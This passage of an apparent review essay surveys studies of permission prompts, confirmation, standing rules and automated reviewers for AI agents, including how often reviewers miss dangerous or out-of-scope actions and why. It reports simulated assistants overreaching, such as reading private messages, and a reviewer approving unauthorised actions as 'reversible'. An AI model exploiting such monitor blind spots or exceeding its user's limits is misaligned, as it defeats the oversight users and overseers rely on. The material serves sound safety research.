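None of the five ratings individually differed significantly between the groups. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was .213 for transparency and 1.000 for each of the others. The groups differed only when the researchers tested all five ratings together, and that result was barely significant (p = .047). Confirmation explained about 2.4% of the variation in the combination of ratings that best separated the groups. The paper doesn't report each group's average ratings, so the direction of this small effect is unknown.

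Hennekeuser and colleagues conclude that confirmation affects the experience as a whole, but the second test they cite in support can't show that confirmation made a difference, because it examined confirmation, age and gender in a single model. With about 230 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in any one rating, but could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2. Confirmation therefore seems unlikely to have a large effect on trust in a setting like this.

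However, participants had little to worry about, because the trip was imaginary and they had just supplied the details that the chatbot asked them to confirm. The confirmation also appeared as another chat message, so the experiment didn't test whether a separate dialog box would have made people feel more in control.

### What people want to be asked about

People have stronger opinions about confirmation when an agent is about to do something that matters. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Apple in which a researcher secretly played the agent. Twenty employees of a large technology company typed requests and watched the "agent" move a cursor around a holiday rental site or an online shop. It completed one task correctly, got stuck in a loop on another, and chose the wrong dates or warranty on a third.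 It also began a payment or opened a chat with customer service.

When the agent was working normally, participants wanted to be able to see what it was doing. One said this gave "a perception that human still have control". But they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch closely in real life, because then the agent would save them little time. The feeling of control seems to have come partly from knowing they could watch.

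When the agent went wrong, many users pressed the interrupt button and typed a new instruction. They also wanted to go back to an earlier step instead of starting over. Some pointed out that an interrupt button doesn't help someone who isn't watching, and wanted the agent to report its own errors, though it could report only the errors it noticed.

Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, but not necessarily any earlier. One was happy for it to log in and add a payment method, as long as it stopped before the final click. Another thought people would stop hesitating over small payments, such as for a pizza, after the first few went well.

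Familiarity mattered as well as risk. Participants would let an agent proceed with a task on a website they knew, but wanted explanations and pauses on one they didn't, even when little was at stake. One mentioned registering a bus card for the first time. This is sensible because an unfamiliar process can go wrong in ways the user doesn't expect, but a user who doesn't know the process may not recognise a wrong step when the agent asks about it.

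These participants were technically experienced, and they were telling researchers at their own company what they would like. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) studied 31 people who had never used an agent. Each tried two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with OpenAI's Operator or a rival agent, Manus.

Some participants expected the agent to ask more questions than it did. One was wary of its holiday plan partly because it hadn't asked whether they wanted one bed or two. Other participants were surprised by what an agent asked them to do. Operator told users to press "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides, and one person thought they were being asked to make the slides. "You're throwing the job back at me," the participant complained. Asking users to get involved can therefore lower their confidence if they don't understand why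 the agent needs them.

Seeing the agent at work didn't reliably give these newcomers a sense of control either. Manus produced its log faster than people could read it, and one participant couldn't tell whether "clicking element" meant something had gone wrong. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error. When Operator froze, many didn't realise it had failed, and some blamed the website or themselves. Even so, average usability ratings were good or better for most combinations of task and agent.

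Participants also sometimes had more control than they felt they had. Several wanted a pause or stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working, but some people missed the message about this, or worried that sending one would make it lose its progress.

### Checking during a task or at the end

A user who wants to be asked only before the final click may find out too late that an early step went wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use three commercial agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. One said that more frequent confirmation "would really help my confidence in the agent".

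The researchers then built a model to decide when an agent should stop and ask. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. For a shopping task, they set p at 87.5% and the number of steps at eight. The chance of a faultless run is 0.875⁸, or about 34%, so a user who checks only at the end will find a mistake about two times in three. The user must then search the whole history for the mistake and wait while the agent repeats everything from that point. Each pair of steps has a 77% chance of being right, so a user who checks after every two steps will find mistakes sooner and have less to search, but has to stop four times.

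For each place where the next check could go, the model adds up

expected time = time to check + (chance that all steps were right × time for the rest) + (for each step that might contain the first error, its chance × time to find the error, correct it, redo the work and finish)

It starts from the end of the task and works backwards to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total.

Zhou and colleagues tested these checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent made a mistake in all six of those runs and none in a seventh. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. They were preferred by 39 people, and seven preferred to check at the end. In a questionnaire, 83% agreed that checkpoints helped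 prevent harmful errors.

That figure reflects participants' opinions, and the researchers don't report how often people missed an error with each method. The preference also has explanations other than safety. Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early, but they saved almost no time when it came in the middle and took slightly longer when it came late. Participants also found it confusing to search a long history for one wrong step.

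People can miss an error even when they are looking for one. In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

The model minimises time and does not include harm. In the model, the agent can correct any mistake by trying again, which is true of a wrong item in a shopping basket but not of an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

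Participants wanted more checks for important tasks and fewer for tasks that seemed easy. Many regarded shopping as trivial, but the agent was least accurate at each step in that task, and its mistakes frustrated them. If designers ask for confirmation only where users expect trouble, they may omit it where the agent most often fails.

### Taking part and catching errors

A study by He and colleagues measured how people felt about an agent and whether its work was correct. In a simulation, 248 people used the agent to do six everyday tasks. It ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and wrote a plan before carrying it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct overall and on three of the tasks.

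| | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Approving actions significantly improved accuracy only for the trip to Japan, and even then more than three-quarters of the results were wrong. Editing the plan fixed a few of the currency exchanges but caused errors in some of the alarms, which the agent would otherwise have set correctly.

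Taking part did not significantly change how much people trusted the agent, or how well their trust matched its performance. But those who could edit the plan were less confident in it, and those who could approve actions were less confident in how the agent had carried them out. Both groups also found the work more demanding. These results are evidence against the idea that being consulted gives people a false sense of security. However, participants had to do much more than press "OK". They could rewrite a plan or fill in the details of an action by hand, and the difficulty of doing so may have made them doubt themselves.

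The trip to Japan allows the closest comparison between judgement and success. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, approving actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. But it didn't make people better at judging whether the result was right. Of those who approved actions, 62% misjudged the outcome, by trusting a wrong result or doubting a right one, compared with 63% of those who had no involvement.

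Many people also trusted flawed plans. In the groups that could not edit plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted the flawed ones for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest. The plans looked convincing because they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for.

He and colleagues also asked participants to rate the risk of each task. People who saw more risk tended to trust the agent less and to feel less confident. Those with more experience of automated assistants saw less risk, but were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded. Risk ratings were somewhat higher when the plan was worse, but all the flawed plans belonged to the three riskier tasks, so people may have been reacting to the money involved rather than the flaws.

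The study's main results don't compare risk ratings between the four groups, which would have directly tested whether taking part makes an action seem safer. The study also didn't measure how much control people felt they had. Hennekeuser and colleagues measured this through questions about autonomy, but did not test whether people could catch errors.

### Can the question itself be reassuring?

A confirmation step might lower perceived risk by suggesting that someone is checking the action. People may think the agent is doing this if they assume it asks because it has recognised a danger. One of Cheng's participants thought it would help a lot if an agent asked before spending money, because "it expresses it has some logic" about when to use their information. This is one person's view of an imagined agent, but it shows that people can take a question as a sign of good judgement. That inference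 is often mistaken, since a program with a fixed rule can ask before every payment without understanding any of them.

Users might also be reassured because they expect to catch any mistakes themselves. This is conjecture, as none of these studies asked people whether they thought they would notice a mistake. If it is true, users and developers could each leave responsibility for safety to the other. The user assumes that the agent wouldn't propose anything dangerous, while the developer relies on the user to catch it if it does. The people who expected the agent in the cooking game to correct itself were making a similar assumption.

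The experiments give little support to the idea that being asked for confirmation makes people feel safer. In the German study, confirmation didn't significantly change people's trust or sense of control, and in the study by He and colleagues, taking part lowered confidence. Neither result rules out a small effect, or a larger one for actions with real consequences.

Confirmation can also reassure people for a good reason, by letting them see that the agent's work is right. A participant in the checkpoint study compared the agent to a new employee and said they would want to see its intermediate work until it had been correct several times. This is a reasonable way to build trust if the person examines the work.

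Being asked for confirmation might instead make an action seem more dangerous, since "Are you sure?" suggests there is a reason for doubt. People who expect an agent to ask before every risky step may also take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. This too is conjecture, but many of the Apple participants wanted an agent that would interrupt them only when it mattered. A user of such an agent might carefully check its request to pay for a holiday rental but not the dates it chose several steps earlier.

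## Which permission designs bring perceived risk closer to actual risk?

A permission design can bring perceived risk closer to actual risk by making people warier of dangerous actions, or by making an agent's actions about as harmless as people already assume they are. The available studies show which actions each design allowed and, in one case, how much control people felt they had, but they don't measure how risky each action seemed under different designs.

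### Three designs for the same day

Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven served its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

One group allowed or denied each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions, allowed eight, and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

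| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having users approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. All three groups let most required actions through. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar (25.0 points) among participants assigned at random.

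Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule doesn't block anything, though it may feel like a cautious compromise. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

This explains how the overreach got through, but not why the rule-writers did worse at prompts than people who were prompted for every action. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Their rate was higher for all seven actions, including reading private messages (74% versus 35%).

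Selection explains part of the difference, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it. But the rule-writers still let 60.4% of overreach through when automatic blocks are counted as refusals and automatic approvals as consent. The rarity of overreach doesn't explain the difference, since about half of the rule-writers' prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% in the group that saw every prompt.

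Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. A prompt that arrives as promised might also make the assistant seem obedient, and therefore safe. Yan's experiment can't test either explanation, but it does show that the preferences people stated beforehand were a poor guide to their later decisions. Participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions after saying, before the day began, that the assistant should never take such actions.

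Some of those changes of mind may have been reasonable. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the first group approved. A person can also dislike optional purchases in principle and still want $12 travel insurance. Private information is a clearer case, because both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, though they couldn't know in advance what would happen that day.

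The rules blocked a third less overreach than approving every action did, but participants in all three groups reported feeling a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between groups. These participants' sense of protection did not change with their actual protection.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send back to them before they choose it. An agent could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. Neither idea has been tested in this setting.

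### How automated review works in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated review as a preview in March 2026. By August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

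Anthropic explains that many actions go ahead without review by the model, including reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project. Narrow standing rules still apply, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script. The model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A fast filter instructed to err towards blocking clears most of these, and a slower check reasons about the rest.

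The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to make a bad decision. A human approver often has little information besides those explanations.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts. Users therefore see far fewer requests, and the ones they see are more likely to follow a problem.

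In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands and the human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those using auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those using manual approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people who used it may have had different skills or delegated different tasks. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of sessions.

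The percentages also don't show how often each kind of session gets flagged. If auto mode sessions were three times as likely to be flagged, perhaps because they run longer, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. That is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

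### Limits that a reviewer doesn't know about

Independent researchers found many more misses when an action was wrong only because it broke an unstated limit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't state this limit.

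The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the user's limits and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. These rates give a d' between about −0.3 and 0.2, where 0 is chance, so there is no good evidence that any of the reviewers could tell permitted actions from those outside the limits.

This is consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while most of these actions looked like ordinary maintenance. Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates don't estimate how often reviewers fail in everyday use.

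Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which objects the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers became more accurate, not just stricter. Switching to stronger reviewing models had not produced a consistent improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they also proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

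The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user might forget a limit or describe it badly. But the results suggest that asking people to state limits at the start uses their judgement better than asking them about each command. The user knows whose files the agent should leave alone, and can say so once, while still thinking about the goal, instead of deciding later when an "ask" rule prompts them.

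### Assistants that learn from past choices

A program could also infer people's limits from their earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data to complete a task, such as passport details to book a trip. They could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time, or always refuse.

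The researchers then built a program to predict these decisions by giving a language model the person's earlier answers, some background about them, and predictions based on people who made similar choices. It was right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting approval would have been right 69.3% of the time, because participants allowed much more than they refused. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the program's accuracy fell to 66.9%.

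Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only about a quarter of the requests. An assistant that acted only on those predictions would leave the user to decide the other requests, about three quarters of the total.

With refusal as the signal, the program had a d' of about 2.1 and a c close to zero, much better than the testers who missed the planted commands. But these figures measure agreement with the user, not safety. When participants wrongly believed that a task required some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, and a program that learns from their choices will learn such mistakes too.

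The test also left out the harder decisions, because it included only "always" and "never" answers and excluded those that applied to one occasion, which were more than half of the total. For payment details, the program was right 59.1% of the time, but it mostly erred by refusing what people would have allowed, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous.

Learning from real approvals would add the problem of fatigue. Wu and colleagues had asked participants about privacy at the start and warned them with every question that the assistant might request too much. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a program that learned from them could predict their choices very accurately by approving everything. It would then automatically approve the kinds of requests that users had approved without paying attention. Salerno and colleagues advised against treating repeated approvals as a preference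 because of this risk.

Users would at least need a way to correct such a program. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that learn from users' decisions without letting users prevent or undo what the systems learn. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests having a model propose new rules based on past decisions and missed attacks, then testing the rules before they take effect. Testing would catch some bad rules, provided the tests include cases the user got wrong.

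### Interruption and protection

Two surveys from 2026 found few designs that avoid both constant interruption and weak protection. Wang and colleagues examined 59 papers and 21 deployed agents. Fifteen of the agents used approval prompts, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules. The researchers concluded, from their own assessment of each type of design rather than an experiment, that none combined low effort with strong protection. They rated approval prompts as strong protection because nothing sensitive happens without consent, but the testers' low catch rate shows how much this protection depends on people reading what they approve.

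Agents also tend to accumulate permissions, since each "always allow" gives them more freedom. Only two of the 21 deployed agents helped users take any of that freedom back. Among the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. When a user returned to an old session in Claude Cowork, the session still had access to a folder it had been given earlier, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access permanently within the app. Someone who has forgotten granting a permission months ago will underestimate what the agent can do, however carefully they considered the original request.

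The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested mostly either prompted users frequently or let a model decide with little explanation or user control. Asking only about riskier actions is a promising alternative. Wang and colleagues cite one such system, RTBAS, which stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the deployed agents they surveyed had adopted it.

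### Making mistakes reversible

If a user can easily undo an agent's mistake, a careless approval costs little, and the user's relaxed attitude becomes more accurate.

People seem to distinguish actions in roughly this way. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used an agent for five tasks. They most wanted it to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale) and trusted it least with that task. Checking which assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same response, perhaps because the students could verify the answer themselves. Only the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so the study can't separate those two concerns.

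Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for reversing an action exactly: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post fails the last condition if someone has already read it.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from those whose actions need no undoing to those whose actions nobody can fully undo. When one of them later reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were more cautious. A label such as "reversible" on an approval prompt could therefore reassure people without good reason.

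Undoing a change can also cause harm. In one test, an agent edited a file, and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased both edits. A method that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the other person's, but when the edits overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved.

Using reversibility to decide when to ask for permission did not reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi tested this approach on recorded agent runs. In the 1,209 runs with no attack, their system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every change. It would have asked about the harmful action in all 29 of the attacks they could analyse, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but all 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as possible leaks of information.

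Reversibility also doesn't mean that the user has agreed to an action. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In 15 cases, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small. A user who had forbidden the action might not accept that as a reason to approve it.

Finally, undo helps only people who notice that something has gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people checked an agent's work by running tests and inspecting the output, but they often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied considerably. Yan proposes a short countdown before a reversible action so the user can cancel it. This might help someone who is watching, but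 people often delegate tasks so they don't have to watch.

### Whether fewer prompts keep people alert

The argument for having agents ask permission less often is that reviewers have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a simulation in which more frequent requests improve oversight up to a point, then make it worse as the reviewer tires. The simulation used a small set of coding actions and has not yet been tested against real reviewers.

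Selective prompting should also make harmful requests a larger share of the requests that users see. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. At the rates Anthropic measured in March, a reviewing model would flag 83 of the harmful requests and about 40 of the harmless ones. Two-thirds of the flagged requests would be harmful, so a user who saw only those would have good reason to read them.

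How users respond to the requests they see matters at least as much. The table assumes that users who see every request catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did. It assumes that users who see only flagged requests approve 46.1% of the harmful ones, the rate at which the automated review group in Yan's study approved overreach. These rates come from different tasks and people, so the totals are only illustrative.

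| Design | Prompts | Harmful actions that run (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| User answers every request | 10,000 | 86 |
| Model asks the user about flagged requests | about 123 | 55 |
| Model blocks flagged requests | 0 | 17 |

Showing users only the requests that the model flags reduces the number of prompts, but users can still approve the overreach it flagged. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven cases of overreach, and participants then approved nearly half of them. These participants saw ten prompts and knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, yet they approved slightly more overreach than participants who saw all 18 prompts.

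This counts against the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful. But the study took about 11 minutes, too little time for much fatigue to build up, so it is not a full test. The prompts also didn't explain why the model had flagged an action. Stating the consequences might have helped more than asking less often.

The opposing argument is that people who are never asked will stop thinking about risk. Seeing a bad request can warn them. In Wu and colleagues' study, the share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79% when the assistant asked for unnecessary data as well as what it needed. An automated reviewer that quietly blocks such requests removes that warning. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that people can't judge how far to trust a safeguard they don't know exists.

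Asking users for permission doesn't guarantee that they think about risk. Anthropic's testers saw dozens of permission prompts and became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on. An agent could instead show users what it had tried to do and what the reviewer had stopped, without requiring a decision each time. It is unknown whether people would read such a list.

The evidence favours letting a model block commands that are dangerous in almost any setting, since people caught so few of them. Prompts make more sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as whether a colleague still needs a file. But a reviewer may not recognise those cases, as the tests by Yang and colleagues showed. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, but someone who hasn't seen a prompt for months would have to remember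 to do so without being asked.
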